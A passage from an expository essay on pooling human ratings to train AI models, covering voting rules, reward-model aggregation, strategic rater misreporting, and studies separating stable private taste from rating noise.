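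For shared decisions, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest using their set of reward functions to limit the risk to every group. Suppose one moderation rule scores 9 with four fifths of users and 1 with the rest, while another scores 6 with the larger group and 5 with the smaller. The first has the higher average, 7.4 against 5.8, but the second is much better for the group that does worst. Even if we knew each person's taste perfectly, somebody would still have to decide how to weigh one person's preferences against another's when choosing a rule.

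## The view that pooling is a vote and not a measurement

People who disagree about a rule they must all live under often settle it by voting. On this view, a developer who pools judgments about values is holding an election. If 60 of 100 raters want a chatbot to refuse a request and 40 want it to help, the majority has decided that it should refuse. That decision doesn't estimate anything, so it can't be accurate or inaccurate, but it can be unfair if the developer chose a bad counting rule or let the wrong people vote.

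On this view, the 40 need not be mistaken. They can still think the chatbot should help while accepting that somebody had to decide.

### Two defences of majority rule

The epistemic defence of majority rule is that majorities tend to be right. It rests on results such as Condorcet's jury theorem, so it applies only when there is a right answer. The procedural defence is that majority rule treats voters as equals, which it does even when there is no right answer. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result (possibly a tie), counts every vote equally, favours neither option in advance and lets one changed vote break a tie.

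According to the epistemic defence of voting, each additional competent voter makes the right answer more likely to win. The procedural defence is that a vote gives a fair say to the people entitled to decide, so a family of four choosing a restaurant gains nothing by polling 400 neighbours. A bigger sample of raters shows more precisely how an electorate would vote, but only if the raters come from that electorate.

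The procedural defence fits most rating projects badly. Developers hire the raters, rarely tell them that they are voting, and release the model to people who had no say. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out that developers already set the voting weights when they decide who enters the labelling pool.

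The votes may not express opinions either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a view, or make one up on the spot, especially on questions of value. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Elections count careless votes too, but that is a weak defense here, because a careless voter has at least had the chance to decide something, while a rater clicking through prompts may not know there is anything to decide.

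### A mild preference against a strong one

Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B by 1 point, and 40% prefer B by 10 points. If each rater picks the reply they prefer, A wins 60 to 40. If they give scores and the developer averages them, B wins by $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$ points.

Adding raters won't resolve whether to use the majority vote or the average score. As the panel grows from 11 raters to 101, the majority becomes more likely to pick A, as it did with the offensive joke. But the chance that the average score favours B also rises, from about 97% to nearly 100%. With larger panels, two developers who hired the same people but used different methods could become more certain of opposite answers.

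Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more realistic case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company asks users of its college admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the company trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts low-income students a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a model to people's ratings recovers the average benefit of each option, but that no method can always recover this average from comparisons between options, even with unlimited data.

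But averaging has its own problems. It assumes that a point means the same to everybody, although some people use more of the scale than others. It also gives the most power to whoever feels most strongly, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. People can also exaggerate their scores. If everyone gives their favourite reply 10 out of 10 and the other 0, averaging becomes majority rule, and A wins by an average of 2 points.

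### How a reward model counts votes

Developers mostly collect comparisons and fit the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which LoRe also starts from. If A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, so only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

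The formula suits chess, where the stronger player doesn't win every game. But it ignores which rater made each judgment. If 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the fitted scores are the same as if every rater picked A 60% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters differ, the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, which is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another option, averaged over the other options. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof, and trace its central equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. It assumes that the developer knows the true share of raters behind every comparison, and that each option can have any score:

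1. At the best fit, a small change in any one score no longer improves the fit. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each option's predicted wins, averaged over its opponents, equal its actual wins, averaged the same way. The actual average is the Borda count.
2. Let $f(t)$ be the average of $\sigma(t-r(z))$ over all options $z$, counting an option's contest with itself as a tie. Then $f(r(x))$ is the predicted average for option $x$, and so equals its Borda count.
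3. $f$ always rises with $t$, so a higher Borda count means a higher score.

With only two options, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with three it may not be. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply B wins the Borda count, although most raters ranked A first.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
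|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | −0.31 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.55 |

B comes first, although 60% of raters like A best. The fitted model gives A only a 42% chance of beating B. This isn't obviously unfair, because 40% of raters rank A last and none rank B last. The Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness.

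Many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's answer before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so this step changes the winner to A.

The winner also depends on the list of candidates. If the language model that wrote the replies had produced four nearly identical versions of B, and raters split evenly between them, each version would have a Borda count of 0.58. A would then win with 0.60, even though no rater had changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar replies must be to count as close.

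### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Under Borda count, reply B beats reply A when reply C is on the list but loses to A when C is removed. It seems odd that a reply nobody ranks first should determine which of the other two wins, and we might look for a rule that avoids this.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that avoiding it has a price. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

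- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always becomes the group's ranking.

Borda count violates the condition about X and Y. Majority votes on each pair satisfy all three conditions but may not produce a ranking. If a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

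The theorem shows that choosing any voting rule means giving something up, though not that all voting rules are equally bad. It doesn't apply to averaged ratings because they use more information than rankings contain, but averaging assumes that different people's points are comparable.

A method called Nash learning allows for such cycles. It treats training as a game between two policies, where a policy is a set of probabilities, one for giving each reply. It looks for a policy that no other would beat, on average, in a majority vote. For the three groups above, that policy would give each reply a third of the time.

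Real reward models may not even satisfy the unanimity condition. A real model scores every reply with the same parameters, so it can't set each score freely. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank Y above X even though every rater prefers X. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that reweighting the training loss can restore unanimity.

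### Lying about third place

Raters can exploit Borda count without lying about their favourite. In the three-reply example, A's supporters like C least, but if slightly more than a third of them claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls below 0.60 and A wins.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined two existing training methods for raters with diverse preferences. Both were open to manipulation, and with one of them, a single dishonest rater could in the worst case ruin the result for everybody. The researchers also proved that a method under which no rater can ever gain by lying may deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, where $k$ is the number of raters, so the guarantee gets weaker as raters are added. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a voting rule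 under which nobody can gain by lying must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

They propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking medians. If five raters want to weight some quality at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last one claims to want 500, the average jumps from 3 to 102 but the median stays at 3. Under extra assumptions, raters gain little by lying with this method, and it still approaches the best average result as data accumulate.

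Wojtowicz and colleagues found a setting in which ordinary pooled training rewards honesty. In it, the model chooses between two replies with the probabilities its scores imply, instead of always giving the higher-scoring one. They assume that raters' preferences are weighted sums of known features, that raters answer without noise, and that the training questions match the ones the model will face later. Each person's average outcome is then the same as if the model answered every question by picking a rater at random and giving the reply that rater chose. Lying could only hurt a rater, because the model would sometimes follow the false answer.

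The results are compatible because the lie about C benefits the rater when the developer trains the model towards a single winner, but not when every vote shifts the odds a little. How often raters lie in practice is a separate question. A paid rater who will never use the chatbot has little reason to lie, but an activist in a public consultation might have one.

### How much average welfare is lost

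Even if everyone is honest, a vote based on comparisons can miss the option that would do people the most good on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this shortfall in the worst case. They assume that each person gets some benefit between 0 and 1 from each reply and chooses between replies according to their own Bradley–Terry model, where $\beta$ sets how consistently people pick the reply that benefits them more. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst possible population.

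| $\beta$ | How often people pick a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees in the middle column apply when each person makes only one comparison, and Nash learning achieves them. An example with $\beta = 5$ and a long list of replies shows why no method can do better. One special reply is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other reply is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the 20%. The special reply has an average value of 0.20, and the others 0.08. But it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the 20% nearly always choose it and the 80% choose against it only 62% of the time. The other replies also split evenly when compared with each other, so even a million raters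 wouldn't reveal which reply is the special one.

The problem gets worse as people become more consistent. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred A by 1 point and 40% preferred B by 10. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with those points as score differences, A's supporters pick A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters almost always pick B. A then wins just 44% of comparisons, so the vote favors B, as the averaged ratings did. If everyone always picked their favorite, A would win 60% of comparisons, and the votes would no longer reflect how much people care. Asking each person more questions can also recover that information. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter.

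Standard preference training can do much worse than the Borda column suggests. Developers also keep the trained model close to the model they started from, so it may have to choose mostly among replies that raters seldom compared directly, and the fitted scores for those replies can be badly wrong. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this setting, but Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without limit if the developer pairs replies in certain ways.

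These populations were designed to make the methods fail, so they don't show how much a typical vote loses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, studied real tastes using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training, then used held-back ratings to measure how well each method served six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children. A distortion of 1 means a group did as well as it would with the best single mix of coffees for that group, within the study's limits.

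| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 |
| Each coffee equally often | 1.12 |
| Different mixes for different groups | 1.08 |

Nash learning raised the population's average satisfaction, but the worst-served group would have been better off with coffee picked at random. Serving different groups different coffee fixes most of this, as advocates of individual taste would expect, since one person's coffee doesn't affect anyone else.

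For decisions that everyone shares, Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest maximising average welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen floor. In effect, this gives extra voting weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested the idea on the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot replies. Under ordinary pooled training, some of these people did worse than if the model had chosen between replies at random. A floor prevented that but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's. It is hard to say in general whether such people deserve protection, because they could be the low-income students in the Pell Grant case or people who want the chatbot to insult everyone.

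### Choosing the rule openly

If pooling is a vote, developers should be able to say who voted and how the votes were counted. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. The theory doesn't transfer perfectly, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot has practically unlimited possible replies and the model changes as developers collect data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Dai and Fleisig with pointing out this mismatch.

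One way to avoid this is to vote on principles instead of replies. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed statements about how an AI system should behave and voted on one another's. The researchers selected statements by those votes, then grouped and rewrote them into a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on the constitution written by the company Anthropic. The article also cautions that the process is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues reduced this effect by favouring statements with support in each of the participants' main opinion groups.

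A public constitution is much easier to read and dispute than a million comparisons. But the researchers still decided how to merge and word the principles. A fair vote on a principle also matters little if the model doesn't follow it, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow each principle.

The most famous attempt to put moral questions to the public is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that it had collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. That year, Noothigattu and colleagues used the data to design a voting system for such cars. They modelled the choices of about 1.3 million players and averaged these models into one. In a new dilemma, the car could use the averaged model to predict immediately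 which outcome the players would collectively choose, without polling anyone.

Critics object that the players were volunteers who happened to find a website, and that the game made them choose between lives by traits such as age and sex. When Bigman and Gray (2020) gave people the option of treating everyone equally, most chose it. A German government commission had already ruled out programming cars to choose between people by personal features, whatever the public might prefer. Seth Baum has argued more generally that someone must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them before any vote takes place, so voting can't relieve designers of every ethical decision. This seems right, and it applies equally to a developer who hires twelve raters and takes the majority.

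### Notes that both camps find helpful

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a rule that deliberately departs from majority voting. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe its model of the rating that person $i$ gives note $j$:

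$$r_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_i\delta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $\alpha_i$ is the rater's leniency and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The product $\gamma_i\delta_j$ is large when the rater's political leaning matches the note's. The remaining term, $\beta_j$, is the note's quality, and X shows notes that score high enough on it. The system estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without asking raters about their politics.

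Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another. In the larger camp, 90% find note X helpful, against 10% in the smaller. Note Y gets 65% in both. X wins a simple vote, 74% to 65%. The model, however, attributes most of X's support to politics. Leaving aside some technical corrections, it treats X's quality as the midpoint between the two camps, 50%. Y stays at 65% and wins, so a large camp can't push a note through just by outnumbering the other.

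This is an odd kind of vote, because many notes make factual claims. The rule builds trust across camps, but it also means that a true note can fail because one camp dislikes it. "Quality" is also a debatable name for $\beta_j$, which measures how helpful people find a note after the model adjusts for their politics.

The team that built the system at Twitter, as X then was, tested it partly through its effects, by checking whether people of different political views found the notes helpful and whether notes made them less likely to share misleading posts. Goyal and colleagues, who are outside researchers, propose four criteria that don't require anyone to decide which notes are correct:

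- The estimates should settle quickly as ratings come in.
- They should move little when some raters try to manipulate them.
- The system should be able to tell informative raters from uninformative ones.
- The estimates should approach each note's true quality as ratings accumulate.

A system that gave every note the same score would meet the first two criteria perfectly. The last criterion rules out such a system but can't be checked on real notes, so Goyal and colleagues checked it on artificial data in which they had set the true quality.

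They also propose multiplying $\beta_j$ by a number for each rater that reflects how closely their ratings follow quality once politics is accounted for. On 45 million ratings from the months before the 2024 US presidential election, this version needed 26–40% fewer ratings on widely rated notes to match the original's accuracy. The multiplier can't go below zero, so dissenters can lose influence, but their ratings can't count as evidence for the majority's view, as the three raters' did under Dawid and Skene's method. Dissenters may still lose influence for being right when most people in both camps are wrong.

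## How much disagreement is stable taste and how much is error

Whether a dissenting rating deserves any weight depends partly on whether the rater would give it again. If everyone who disagrees with the majority today would agree with it tomorrow, the spread would come from tired or distracted raters, and a personalised model would have no lasting differences between raters to learn. If all raters would repeat their ratings exactly, averaging would remove real preferences and could produce a score that matches nobody's opinion.

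Adding raters can't show a developer whether disagreement comes from private taste or occasion noise, because both average out at the same rate. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask the same people the same questions again.

### Asking the same people twice

As in the panel example, the correlation between two people's ratings gives the shared part of the variance. The correlation between one person's two rounds of ratings, called the retest correlation, gives the shared and private parts together. Subtracting the first correlation from the second gives the part due to private taste, and subtracting the retest correlation from 1 gives the part due to occasion noise. Leniency affects neither correlation.

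Here are the results when about 40 people per set rated the beauty of 50 images twice:

| Images | Correlation between two people | Retest correlation | Private taste | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.34 | 0.62 | 28% | 38% |
| Unfamiliar computer-generated objects | 0.00 | 0.49 | 49% | 51% |
| Grids of randomly coloured squares | 0.00 | 0.07 | 7% | 93% |

If each person had rated each image only once, the ratings of the objects and the coloured grids would have looked alike. In both sets, different people's ratings are unrelated, so a large panel would give every image nearly the same average. Averaging loses almost nothing for the grids, because hardly anyone had a preference that lasted until the second round, but for the objects it hides fairly consistent preferences that differed from person to person.

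Averaging each person's own ratings over several rounds can also remove noise without removing taste. When students rated faces ten times, the correlation between two students rose from 0.38 with two rounds averaged to 0.49 with all ten. Some of their apparent disagreement was therefore noise, but much of it remained after most of the noise was gone. For objects, the correlation stayed at 0.02 however many rounds the researchers averaged.

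These estimates need a lot of data. In simulations, they were reasonably precise with at least 60 raters and 30 items, and more stable with more than two rounds of rating. Many rating projects have thousands of items but only three or five raters per item, and no second round.

### The beholder index

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp proposed a single number for the balance between private and shared taste in 2006. Let $V_S$ be the variance of the items' shared value, $V_P$ the variance of private taste and $V_L$ the variance of leniency. The beholder index has two versions:

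$$b_1=\frac{V_P}{V_P+V_S}, \qquad b_2=\frac{V_P+V_L}{V_P+V_L+V_S}.$$

Hönekopp's beholder index measures how much of stable taste is private, from 0 (all shared) to 1 (all private). The first version, $b_1$, ignores differences in raters' leniency, while the second, $b_2$, counts them as private taste. Both exclude noise, so estimating them requires raters to judge the same items more than once. Hönekopp found a $b_1$ of about 0.5 for the attractiveness of faces.

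Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to art. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and then do it all again a week later. Some of the women rated by their own taste, with these results:

| Share of the variance in ratings | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | 15.9% | 44.7% |
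| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise, including small differences between sessions | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| $b_1$ | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| $b_2$ | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Leaving leniency aside, private taste accounted for about 66% of the disagreement over the artworks and 57% over the faces. Most of the disagreement was therefore stable for at least a week, even for faces, where people agree fairly well.

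The index also limits how well a crowd's average can predict one person's settled opinion. The average of an unlimited panel correlates with that opinion at $\sqrt{1-b_1}$, which is 0.80 for these faces and 0.51 for the artworks. A single earlier rating by the same person correlates with it at the square root of the retest correlation. Leder and colleagues report retest correlations of 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for art, which gives 0.89 and 0.84. The crowd's average is therefore a better predictor than the person's own earlier rating only when $1-b_1$ is larger than the retest correlation, which happens when people share most of their taste but report it inconsistently. Neither the faces nor the artworks meet that condition.

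The remaining women rated each picture by how much they thought other people would like it. This lowered $b_1$ only from 0.74 to 0.68 for art, and from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces. People evidently have stable and conflicting ideas about what the public likes in abstract art, so a developer can't get raters to apply a common standard by telling them to ignore their own taste.

### A high alpha is not agreement

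Hönekopp devised the index partly because researchers were misreading Cronbach's alpha, a popular statistic published in 1951. Alpha measures how consistently the questions in a psychological test rank the people who take it. Researchers who study faces treat each rater as a test question, so alpha measures the reliability of the mean rating and rises with the number of raters, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Many papers reported a high alpha as evidence that people agree about faces. Hönekopp objected that a high alpha shows only that the average is stable, and found that alpha could be 0.95 when private taste mattered as much as shared taste.

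Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, tested this with a question on which people have no reason to agree. They showed ten students photographs of strangers and asked how much each stranger looked like the student's own mother or father. The correlation between any two students' answers was just 0.08, but alpha was 0.48. At a correlation of 0.10, a panel of 80 would have an alpha of 0.90, which many researchers would report as excellent agreement, even though each person was rating resemblance to their own parent.

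Group averages also agreed much more closely than individuals did in the beauty ratings that Brielmann and Pelli collected for OASIS, a set of 900 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. When they split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976. Two individual raters correlated at about 0.40, and only 15% of people had an average correlation above 0.5 with the others.

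Brielmann and Pelli also had 59 new people rate some of the photographs twice. They attributed 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to personal taste and 23% to noise. This three-to-one ratio of personal to shared taste depends on squaring the correlations before comparing them. A squared correlation measures how much of the variance in one person's ratings another person's ratings predict, but the shared part of the variance is the correlation itself. Without squaring, the OASIS figures are roughly 40% shared taste, 48% personal taste and 12% noise, so personal taste is still larger, but only by about 1.2 to 1.

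The choice of method matters just as much for faces. From one set of attractiveness ratings, Kramer and colleagues estimated shared taste at 37% using squared correlations and 69% using the beholder index. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which method each one used.

### The index depends on the items and the question

Even with one method, the share of taste that is private depends on which faces are rated. If the faces in the experiment by Leder and colleagues had varied twice as much in shared attractiveness, while private taste stayed the same, the index would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.22. Kramer and colleagues found 0.31 for unfamiliar faces, compared with Hönekopp's 0.49, and suggest that their figure was lower because their photographs covered a wider range of ages. Their student raters would tend to agree that older faces were less attractive.

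In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024) found that using more diverse faces increased the shared part of judgments, as did asking for a yes or no instead of a rating on a scale. Shared variance was larger than private variance for masculinity, which people can see fairly directly, but smaller for trustworthiness, which they have to infer. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues, in *The unique contributions of perceiver and target characteristics*, likewise found that judgments of character depend more on who is judging than judgments of appearance do.

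Shared and personal taste contribute close enough to equally to judgments of trustworthiness that studies can differ on which contributes more. Kramer and colleagues, using only ten raters, estimated the shared part at 59% for unfamiliar faces and 45% for celebrities. A later review, *Face evaluation*, concludes that differences between raters explain most of the meaningful variance in such judgments.

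The largest comparison across kinds of image, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024), reanalysed ratings from more than 1,500 twins. Stable differences between people, including leniency, made up 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The researchers first removed anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, so these figures describe fairly consistent people.

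Comparing twins also tests for private taste without relying on people to repeat their ratings. A rater might give the same odd score twice because they remember it, but that would not make their twin give it too. Averaged over the three kinds of image, ratings correlated at 0.54 between unrelated people, 0.60 between non-identical twins and 0.64 between identical twins. Families therefore share some of what counts as private taste among strangers. The differences between the correlations are small, but they are hard to explain if everything beyond the shared value is noise.

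### How much one person's ratings vary

Memory is a serious worry for every retest, because people who recall their first rating and repeat it to be consistent will seem to have firmer tastes than they do. To measure this in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Maria Pombo, Aenne Brielmann and Denis Pelli gave each of 75 photographs a first name, such as Brooke or Fred. People rated the photographs twice from 1 to 7. In another round, they saw only the names and rated the photographs from memory.

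The difference between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91 points when the pictures were in view and 2.23 when people rated from memory alone. Pombo and colleagues assumed that people combine memory with a fresh look in the statistically best way, and calculated that the 0.91 would have been 1.00 without memory. Memory therefore made people look only slightly more consistent. Its effect was much larger when people had a single photograph to remember, where the same correction raised the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.52.

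The ellipse ratings, which people could in principle get right, were no steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.97 before the correction for memory and 1.07 after it. Inconsistency in a person's repeated ratings is therefore a poor clue to whether a question has a right answer.

People were less consistent when the photographs resembled one another. For 75 pictures of sunsets, the standard deviation was 1.31. People also tended to rate each sunset closer to the rating they had just given the previous picture. Comparisons of chatbot replies may have the same problems, since two replies to the same prompt are often about as similar.

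### Replies, essays and hate speech

The few studies that retested people's judgments of AI output suggest that noise can be a large part of the disagreement when the choice is close. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two personalised replies they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgments that a reply was only "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers left them out when they tested models.

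A simple model helps interpret the 68%. Suppose there are no ties, and each person has a settled preference for every pair and reports it correctly with probability $p$. They will give the same answer twice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 0.68 when $p=0.8$. Two people with identical tastes would then also agree only 68% of the time. Asking each of them five times and taking the majority answer would recover their settled preference about 94% of the time. Without these repeats, a developer who saw them disagree on about a third of the pairs might wrongly conclude that they had different values. The 68% is a rough figure because it comes from only ten people, but it is low enough that developers should measure noise before they interpret disagreement.

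Other judgments of AI text are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two replies were. They were highly consistent when they judged some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Different raters agreed well about similarity of form but less about similarity of meaning, so at least some of their disagreement about meaning was probably a stable difference in how they read the replies. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 replies, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, which leaves about 3% of the variance for private taste and noise combined.

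Researchers need repeated judgments to separate taste from error in ratings of AI output, for the same reason Hönekopp did. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) divides the variation in ratings into differences between the things rated, differences between raters, an interaction between the two, and error. It calculates error from how far each rating falls from that rater's own average for that item. If each rater judges each item only once, the rating equals that average, so the calculated error is always zero and all the noise counts as interaction. Anyone who interpreted that interaction as taste would find a lot of it, even if the raters had clicked at random.

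The method behind the beholder index comes from generalizability theory, which educational testers use to find the sources of inconsistency in exam marks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to scores of students' writing. With two tasks and two raters, a reliability-like coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, because the AI raters ranked the students less consistently. LLM judges can therefore add noise as well as any bias they share.

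Disagreement about safety probably reflects both stable taste and error. A hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that much of the disagreement disappears when raters get a full written policy, so under such a policy a dissenting label is more likely to be an error. Without one, some of the disagreement may be about values. But carelessness can still change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed very inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for nearly a fifth of prompts.

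Severity also differs from taste. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to hate speech ratings by people and LLMs. The model estimates each rater's overall severity and identifies questions on which a rater departs from it. When asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, the LLMs were all less severe than their other answers predicted. Correcting for overall severity would not remove this pattern, and neither would averaging the LLMs' ratings, because they all departed in the same direction.

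### Fifty-two critiques and eight hours of discussion

Raters can also separate error from disagreement by checking their work and arguing about it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) applies this to questions without an accessible answer key, such as whether utilitarianism is correct. The dataset contains texts that defend a position and 951 critiques of those texts. Raters scored each critique, rather than the position itself, from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how strongly it counts against the position.

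Three raters agreed closely when they scored critiques of a philosophical argument. The argument claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". The raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since a report of somebody's belief is a plain fact. Another critique points out that calling all her beliefs true assumes a moral claim, and the raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

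To find out how much of the remaining disagreement was error, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours in meetings, and for some time in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Many had arisen because raters interpreted a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. Raters who held opposite views about a conclusion could still agree on how strong a critique of it was.

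The most useful comparison comes from one rater, Emery Cooper, who rated almost the whole dataset and rechecked most of her scores before seeing anyone else's. On a combined measure of distance, her first ratings were 0.123 from the group's final average, and her rechecked ratings were 0.077. After the discussion, everyone's ratings were between 0.058 and 0.069 from that average. Most of her improvement therefore came from rechecking rather than from other people's arguments. She could see LLM judges' ratings while she rechecked, but they seemed to add little.

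Three large disagreements remained. In the first, the raters still found each other's interpretation of a text implausible. In the second, they disagreed about whether the author had already allowed for the objection. Only the third, about how compelling a thought experiment was, resembles a difference of taste.

The final average used to measure the raters' progress includes their own ratings, so the measure is somewhat circular. The raters were also a small group of colleagues. Discussion can bring people closer together without making them more accurate, and it can also leave a group with a more extreme view than most of its members started with, as happened with the deliberating juries in Sunstein's review. But social pressure can't produce agreement when a rater rechecks alone, so Cooper's own figures are the stronger evidence that much of the initial disagreement was error.

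### Paying for honest answers without an answer key

Few developers can set aside eight hours of discussion for every 52 items. Peer prediction is a quicker approach that scores each rater by comparing their answers with other raters' answers. The simplest version pays people for agreeing with the majority, but this gives anyone with unusual taste a reason to lie. In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a way around this problem.

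Each rater gives their own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. If $\bar{x}_k$ is the actual share who choose answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, a rater who chooses $k$ and predicts shares $y_j$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}\;-\;\alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{\bar{x}_j}{y_j}.$$

The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second penalises bad forecasts by a positive number $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the actual shares and the rater's prediction. A minority answer can score well. If 30% of raters prefer the detailed chatbot reply and the predictions average 20%, each of those raters earns $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ from the first term.

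Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own answer as evidence about everyone else's. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) cites a study in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half said they would, and they predicted that 61% of other students would too, while those who refused predicted 30%.

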